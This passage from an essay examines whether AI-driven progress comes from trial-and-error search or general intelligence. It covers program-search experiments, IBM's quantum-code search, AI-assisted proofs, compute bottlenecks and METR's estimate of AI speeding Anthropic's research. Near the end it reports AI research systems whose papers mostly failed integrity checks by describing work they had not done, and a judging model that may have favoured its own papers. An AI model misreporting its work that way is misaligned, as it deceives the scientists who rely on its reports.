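Restating a problem helped even more. The uncertainty inequality limits how tightly a function and its Fourier transform, which breaks the function into waves, can both be concentrated. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three cheaper methods did no better. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so the programs could search a larger class of functions more easily. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. The new formulation improved the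 bound about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve's search had.

Humans rewrote the problem, a step that resembles Watt's invention of the condenser, which was outside the set of designs Smeaton searched. None of the search systems in the comparison could do this, although a general model might be able to.

Gideoni and colleagues also tried a noisy test, in which each method designed a procedure for getting a weak model to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning procedures scored well on the questions used to choose them, but their accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points on new ones. All of them did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had mostly selected procedures that had scored well by chance. The researchers reduced the problem by testing the most promising fifth again before choosing among them.

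### IBM's search for quantum codes

Repeating a noisy test averages out luck, but it may not correct a test that is wrong in the same direction every time. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a search at IBM for ways to protect quantum computers from errors.

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so engineers spread information over extra qubits. An error-correcting code uses n physical qubits to protect k qubits' worth of information. Its distance d is the smallest number of qubit errors that can change the information undetected. A code with distance 2 can detect a single error but cannot correct it. IBM's researchers rated codes by kd²/n, which is 12 for a well-known code with n = 144, k = 12 and d = 12.

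In five runs, language models evolved programs that generated about 200,000 candidate codes for about $400. The runs produced 465 distinct codes, but none of those with a confirmed distance beat the best earlier code of its size.

Cruz-Benito and colleagues also compared the first three runs with a genetic algorithm, which altered the same kind of program by mechanical edits such as changing a number or copying a block. They scored each method by adding up the largest k it found at each of eight settings. The genetic algorithm scored 1,037 after 14,000 evaluations. The best language-model runs scored 704, one after 213,000 evaluations and another after about 50,000. Random search scored 299 after 80,000.

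The genetic algorithm was better at finding large values of k, but every code it found had a distance of 2 or less, so none could correct an error. The language models found some useful codes, including one with n = 288, k = 16 and d = 12. However, they received an estimate of distance, while the genetic algorithm received no information about it. To compare the two methods fairly, IBM would have to give both the same number of evaluations and an accurate measure of distance.

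The language models often received badly wrong estimates of a code's distance. Calculating the distance exactly can take ten minutes or more, so the first three runs used a faster method that searches for undetectable errors and reports the smallest it finds. If it misses the smallest one, it overestimates the distance. For one code with n = 360 and k = 40, the estimate was 24 and the true distance was 2. Because the rating depends on the square of the distance, the error raised the rating from 0.44 to 64, more than five times that of IBM's well-known code. A filter meant to catch implausible estimates failed to reject this one.

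The most successful idea in the first run led the search in the wrong direction. The model identified a particularly simple algebraic form in the code with the largest k and wrote a strategy for producing more codes like it, which raised the program's score by 40 per cent. But every code of this form that the runs found had a distance of 2 or 4. These codes made up 57 per cent of the results of the first three runs, and many were duplicates. The pattern was real, but because the score was faulty, following it produced more useless codes. IBM added exact distance calculations for the top candidates in the last two runs.

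### The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

The strongest evidence for the intelligence side comes from problems that experts had worked on for decades. One is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, which usually takes about n² steps. Another is all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, which usually takes about n³ steps. People had found slightly faster methods for both, but none that lowered the exponent. Computer scientists therefore hypothesized that no method could lower it, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

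In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified, strengthened and extended. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a proof-checking language.

Earlier research had shown that both problems reduce to calculating certain entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Calculating these entries one by one is too slow, and calculating the whole product wastes work on the other entries. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method for multiplying matrices, which relies on an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. That method splits the calculation into branches, and the new algorithm follows only the branches needed to calculate the required entries.

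This saves little with most fast methods. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches with other identities and failed. Schönhage's identity works because many wanted entries can share branches, which keeps the total number of branches small.

This discovery could have come earlier, and it is a clearer example of that than Amodei's case of CRISPR. The matrix method had been in print for 44 years, and checking a new algorithm requires no laboratory, so the main thing missing was the right proposal. The hypotheses may also have discouraged people from looking, much as Palmer's mistaken limit on steam engines could have discouraged anyone who believed it.

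### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude. Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

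The proof took up 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Four days later, a version of 76,000 lines appeared. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, reports that further computer checks confirmed both versions.

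The checking of these results is better documented than the sampling. To tell how much of the success came from good guesses and how much from many trials, researchers would need to know how many attempts failed. Repeated sampling can help a model that succeeds only occasionally. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a correct proof, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, and Lean will identify it.

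A checker can also verify a proof in parts. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right in one attempt out of ten. If Lean checks each step separately, the model needs about 1,000 attempts at individual steps. If Lean could check only finished proofs, the model would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts at the whole proof.

But selection only works if the attempts have a reasonable chance of success. There are about 10¹⁴¹ ways to type 100 letters, so no feasible number of random attempts would produce even a short proof. However many attempts Claude made, its guesses must have been far better than random, and its general training in mathematics and programming made them so.

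Managing a system's attempts cleverly may matter less. Gideoni and colleagues report that Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) found that a very simple search was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open theorems, even when each experiment cost hundreds of dollars.

### Training by reward as selection

Trial and error also helps make language models good at guessing. Developers first train a model to predict text, so it learns from what people have written. Then they usually train it by reward. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.

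Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer earns none, and 2 of 16 attempts are right, so the average score is 0.125. A common training method makes each right attempt more likely, in proportion to how far its score is above the average (0.875), and each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to how far its score is below the average (0.125). In an idealised version, the probability p of a given kind of answer changes at the rate p(r − r̄), where r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to describe natural selection, with reproductive success in place of reward.

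Training by reward therefore meets Campbell's requirements for trial and error. If each round of training doubles the odds that the model uses a good approach, an approach it initially uses in 1 of every 1,000 attempts will appear in about half of its attempts after ten rounds.

FunSearch keeps a program that solves one problem, whereas training changes the model itself, so success on one problem can improve its guesses on others. The training method also calculates which way to adjust each of the model's internal settings, so the changes are not blind.

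Reward can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. In those models, training had mostly moved the trial and error to before the model was used. Longer training on more varied problems may do more than that. Gideoni and colleagues also mention research by Shao and colleagues in which some models improved even when the rewards were random, so not every gain after training comes from selecting better answers.

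This supports Campbell's view that selection underlies much of what looks like pure thought. But a mathematician with a well-trained model still needs fewer trials on a new problem, as those who credit general intelligence would predict. Whether the trials made in training should count depends on whether one takes the mathematician's perspective or the developer's. The developer pays for them but can spread the cost over every problem the model later solves.

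### What the results add to technology

The new algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths will not make existing software noticeably faster. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also describe the algorithms as potentially impractical, because the fixed overhead that this kind of calculation ignores is enormous.

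They think the exponents can probably be improved, and they left out slightly better ones because those required much more complicated algorithms. Any improvement would quickly extend to other problems, because the reductions that once suggested many problems were hard now turn a faster algorithm for one into a faster algorithm for another. These problems include comparing the structures of RNA molecules and choosing which items to pack within a weight limit. But the present method may not lead to a practical algorithm.

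A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has even less direct use, because engineers could already rely on the hypothesis without one. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that always gives the right answer if a more general form of the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that Claude's proof covers this form, so the test is now guaranteed to be correct. But programmers already used a randomised version whose chance of error they can make as small as they like. The proof's methods may turn out to be more useful than the theorem.

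By contrast, AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning computing jobs has little mathematical interest but saves Google a measurable amount of computing every day. A problem's difficulty is therefore a poor guide to how much its solution adds to technology. Spectacular proofs can easily occur alongside unremarkable productivity growth, the combination that puzzled Smith.

The proofs may matter more as evidence of what the models can do than for what they prove. A model that can find an overlooked method in a 44-year-old paper might also find overlooked methods in chip design, data compression or the control of power grids, where computers can run many of the tests. Smith expects in Noahpinion that people will still need to decide which mathematics is worth doing and why. In technology, they also have to decide what the tests should measure, and IBM's search shows how much can go wrong when the measurement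 is poor.

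## AI research as a trial-and-error process

The AI models that find proofs and design proteins are also a technology, and researchers improve them largely by experiment. Forecasts of AI depend more on this case than on any other. In his argument for an intelligence explosion, Good assumed that designing a better machine takes only thought. If it also takes experiments, and those experiments need computing power, then an AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as its designers would still have to wait for processors. Copying the AI would not shorten the wait, because the copies would have to share the same processors.

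### How researchers find improvements

Training a leading language model takes months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so no company can try every idea at full size. Researchers instead train a small model with a proposed change and another without it, using the same text and computing power. They compare the two models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. If the change lowers the loss, they try it on larger models, and the changes that keep helping go into the final training run.

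This works because loss falls quite regularly as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law. A common version is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and α depend on the method. Researchers can fit this curve to small runs and extend it to predict the loss of larger ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Few drug developers have an early test that predicts a drug's final results nearly as well.

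But small runs can also mislead. Kaplan's team advised companies that increased their computing power tenfold to make their models 5.5 times as large but train them on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models to test this advice, and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that model size and the amount of text should grow by the same factor. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that had used the same computing power. Kaplan's team had not adjusted one setting to the length of each run, which made short runs look worse than they should have and caused part of the error. Meanwhile, companies had trained several very large models on too little text.

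The ranking of two methods can also change with scale. Suppose one method's reducible loss is 1/C^0.05 and another's is 1.1/C^0.06, where C is compute measured in multiples of a small run. The second method's loss is 10 per cent higher in the small run, but it becomes lower than the first's once C exceeds 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A laboratory that tested only small models would reject the method that works better at large scale. Larger tests reveal more of these reversals, but 100 runs at a hundredth of full size use as much compute as 10,000 runs at a ten-thousandth.

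These experiments use most of the computing power that goes into research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and training, and that only a minority of it went to the final training runs of released models.

Theory often gives little help in choosing what to try. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Noam Shazeer of Google tested several formulas for one component of a language model, and some worked better than the standard one. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed their success, "as all else, to divine benevolence". Many later models use one of these formulas. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021), also from Google, retested many published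 changes and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mostly minor or had been developed with the same software as the retest. Much of the published progress had therefore been noise or depended on details of the original set-up.

### A few large ideas or many small ones

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. But companies also used far more computing power, and the paper attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance to this increase.

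In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains in efficiency to particular ideas. By the earlier estimate, methods had become about 22,000 times as efficient over the period. The team removed important innovations from small models and measured how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Combined, that is less than a hundredfold, which leaves most of the estimated gain unexplained.

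They found much of the rest when they repeated some comparisons at several sizes. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, handles all the words of a passage at once, while its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads them one at a time. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, but most of the other changes help about equally at every size. Extending the curves to the largest models of 2023 accounted for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to the transformer.

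In small models, then, progress looks like many modest steps, while in the largest models one idea accounts for most of it. That idea would have helped much less if computing power had not grown. New ideas and computing power multiply each other's effects, so how much credit each gets depends on the size of the models compared.

The transformer's inventors tried the design because reading words in sequence wastes processors that can do many calculations at once. Their experiments took little time and hardware, since the basic version trained in 12 hours on eight processors. They arrived at the design by reasoning and confirmed it with quick tests, but most of its value became clear later, in much larger runs.

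On three of four measures of AI capability, Epoch AI found that models trained to reason at length before they answer brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The acceleration on the other three could reflect another large idea, but companies made several changes within a few months, including more training by reward and more computing power for each answer, so the trends don't show how much each change contributed.

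### The forecasts of 2008

When Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008, Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project would at some point improve itself far beyond all others within weeks or even hours. He thought a few deep insights would matter more than hardware or accumulated knowledge. Hanson expected many contributors to improve AI piece by piece, and projects to share or sell what they learned, so that none would get far ahead. He also thought software copies of human brains would probably come before AI designed from scratch.

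In 2023 a pseudonymous writer, 1a3orn, checked the debate's testable claims against later events in a LessWrong post, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM: Whose Predictions Were Better?* Yudkowsky had been right that Cyc, a huge hand-written database of common-sense facts, was a poor route to AI, and that AI would arrive before human brains could be copied into computers. Hanson did better on whether one project's improvements would help others and on how much computing power would matter. 1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, but acknowledged that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw.

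Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the opposite lesson in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017). DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human examples. After three days of playing itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky thought this showed that a simple design could quickly overtake centuries of accumulated human knowledge without needing to trade components with other projects. Hanson replied that a tool's success at one kind of game is weak evidence about a machine that has to do everything.

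Language models partly support both Yudkowsky's view and Hanson's. One fairly simple learning method produces a great range of skills, as Yudkowsky's view suggests, but it needs an enormous amount of human writing and computing power, which fits Hanson's. Hanson said in 2019 that he would change his mind if a single innovation transformed a system's performance, and the transformer comes close to that. But Google published it, OpenAI built its first GPT model on it within a year, and the rest of the industry followed, so even this unusually large innovation did not put one project far ahead of the world.

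The pace of AI development so far supports neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky. Progress has been much faster than Hanson expected, but it has taken years of rising spending instead of a few weeks in one laboratory. Yudkowsky's central forecast, however, is about a stage at which AI does most of the research, so the record up to 2023 could not refute it.

### Whether thinking can replace computing power

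Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a laboratory can substitute research labour, whether from people or AI, for computing power. If research labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to computing power, a laboratory that keeps its output the same will use σ per cent more labour per processor. When σ is below 1, the two are complements and a shortage of one soon limits the value of the other, whereas when σ is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other.

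A standard formula for output is Y = [½L^ρ + ½K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where L is labour, K is computing power for experiments and σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The weights of one half are an assumption. If K stays fixed and AI multiplies L, the pace of research rises as follows:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
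| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No limit |

The row for 0.5 matches the time-share formula for a project that spends half its time on tests. The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of only 2.4 with ten times the labour, but by a factor of more than 130 with a thousand times the labour. We can therefore learn little from ordinary laboratories about the case that matters most.

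*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) gives the best-known estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour. It uses data on staff, wages and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used far more of it per researcher. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of about 2.6 from the strength of this response. An elasticity that high would allow AI labour to replace a great deal of computing power.

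They then divided each company's computing power by the amount needed to train a leading model of the time, because an experiment on a tiny model may reveal little about the largest ones. Leading models had grown so quickly that an experiment near their size had become more expensive, even though each calculation had become cheaper. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra labour is almost useless without more computing power.

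The two estimates conflict because they assume different things about small experiments. The first is more relevant if small runs are good guides at any scale, and the second if the useful size of an experiment grows with the largest models. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the choice depends on the idea being tested, since a small run is enough to judge most modest changes but not a change like the transformer. The data also cover only four companies and rely partly on estimates. Companies may have bought more computing power because new methods made it more productive, rather than because it was cheap, which would make the first estimate too high.

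Tom Davidson (2025), a researcher who has written several forecasts of AI-driven growth, argued that elasticities from the wider economy are a poor guide to AI research. An economy-wide value of about 0.7 would cap the speed-up at roughly sixfold, as in the table. Davidson thinks the value for AI research is closer to 1, partly because researchers with plenty of labour could redesign their work to use less computing power. They can also make training more efficient, so the same processors can run more experiments. But a company that keeps using those savings to train larger models may still be unable to run more experiments of the size it needs.

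### Research taste

When computing power is scarce, better judgement can help even if extra labour cannot, because it raises the value of each experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this kind of research taste in 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. They wrote eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. The model designs an experiment, a coding agent runs it, and the model interprets the result and decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so none gains an advantage by programming better.

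For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt at each. By their definition, a researcher who reaches the same score with half as much computing power, counting experiments run one after another, has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts by this measure.

That matters a lot if experiments are the bottleneck. Needing 43 per cent as many experiments would make a project that spends 80 per cent of its time on them about 1.8 times as fast. Faster thinking alone would make it at most 1.25 times as fast. The 43 per cent figure is the strongest measured evidence so far that a better mind needs fewer trials.

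The study used only eight tasks, with an average of three experts per task, so the "best" expert result is a low standard. If experts' results follow a bell curve, the best of three is only about 0.85 standard deviations above the average expert, and a company's strongest researchers may do better than that. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot learn them in training, but this also prevents other researchers from checking whether the tasks resemble real work.

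The trend is even less certain. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before. The 95 per cent interval for the recent doubling time is 1.7 to 5 months, so another year at that pace would multiply efficiency by anything from 5 to more than 130. The pace must eventually slow, because even an ideal experimenter has to run enough experiments to distinguish the possible answers.

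*TasteVal* gives every researcher a fixed problem, and choosing the problem seems to be harder for AI. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers had compared. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice about 77 per cent of the time and models about 60 per cent, while guessing would give 50. With so few pairs, the models' true rate could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. The benchmark also measures agreement with people, who may be wrong about which project would succeed. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to choose better questions.

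Some people on the intelligence side expect taste to remove the bottleneck. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* describes an AI with so much taste that it could work out the next design from experiments other people had already run. If each doubling of taste made the next one quicker, taste could grow explosively. Suppose the first doubling takes three months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 months. This is Good's series again with time in place of gains, and nobody has measured the 80 per cent. The argument also assumes that old experiments contain enough information to choose the next design. The small runs recorded before 2017 could not have revealed how well a transformer would do at ten thousand times the size, since nobody had trained one.

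### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

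METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main measurement is a single score that combines many benchmarks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes unreleased models, and Mowshowitz notes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

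Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI's help with research, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplied the pace by about 1.7. AI helped mainly by assisting people. It could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, although researchers described early signs that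 it might soon.

Staff reported much larger gains than 1.7. Those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Such estimates can be unreliable. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Models have improved greatly since, but people may still be bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

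METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the gain from output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Code is only part of research, but people would be unlikely to produce so much more of it if it added nothing. Kwa concluded that under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

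These figures allow a rough new estimate of the elasticity, σ, using the same formula with equal weights. The estimate assumes that AI's help with labour caused the whole doubling and that computing power for experiments stayed on its old path. If staff really became 12 times as productive, σ is about 0.55, and unlimited labour would add only a little more speed. If they became 4 times as productive, σ is 1, and more labour could increase speed without limit. If they became 3 times as productive, labour and computing power would have to be perfect substitutes. Because nobody knows how productive the researchers have become, the 2026 evidence is compatible with both of Whitfill and Wu's opposing conclusions.

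A doubling could also result from AI either improving the guesses or increasing the number of trials. Agents that write code quickly let researchers set up more experiments, which fits the selection account, while models with better judgment about what to try help researchers make more progress from each experiment, as the general intelligence account holds. To tell which happened, METR would need to publish how many experiments the company ran for each improvement it adopted.

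METR saw no sign that computing power for experiments, or shortages of data or ideas, would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that experiments are a bottleneck. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more data, and was not confident in its final view. A company can also keep progressing even if more computing power would speed it up. Mowshowitz infers from a simple extrapolation that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away. This assumes that AI will go from assisting researchers to doing research autonomously without meeting a new limit, which METR's evidence cannot establish.

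Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

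In 2008, Hanson expected that no project would get far ahead because ideas would spread, as the transformer later did. If companies now keep their most useful findings secret, and those findings speed up the search for more, a leader could pull away more easily than the record up to 2023 suggests.

### Why other technologies may not speed up as much

AI is unusually well suited to AI research. The experiments are programs, so a model can write them, run them and read the results without anyone handling materials. Small runs usually predict the results of large ones, and the company that wants the results often controls the computers. Software can even improve the equipment, as when AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered computing power for Google. Drug developers have none of these advantages when they test a molecule in patients.

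METR's measure also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the assessment, includes METR's warning that this focus may lead it to overestimate the acceleration, although the benchmark scores have at times understated growth in real-world effects. Training by reward works best on tasks with easily checked answers, so models may improve quickly at them but slowly at judging a noisy experiment on living tissue.

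Early tests in other sciences are discouraging even for work done on a computer. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading AI systems 15 open problems from fields such as plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. None of their 135 papers met all the requirements set by the scientists who supplied the problems, and 114 failed a check of scientific integrity, most often because the system described work it had not done. More time did not help, as one weak system averaged 19.5 hours per problem while the most successful, GPT-6 Astra, typically took 1.3.

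GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers and may have favoured its own, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on quality only about two thirds of the time. But false reports of completed work are a serious problem for any search, because selection then keeps results that nobody obtained. In AI research, a colleague can catch a false report within hours by rerunning the program, whereas repeating an experiment in medicine or materials science may take months.

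Better research taste could still be valuable in those fields, perhaps more than in AI research, because each experiment it avoids is expensive. An AI that was 2.3 times as good as the best experts at choosing drug targets would not shorten a trial like rentosertib's, but it might reduce the number of trials that fail. Drug companies would need many years of trials to learn whether they had such an AI.
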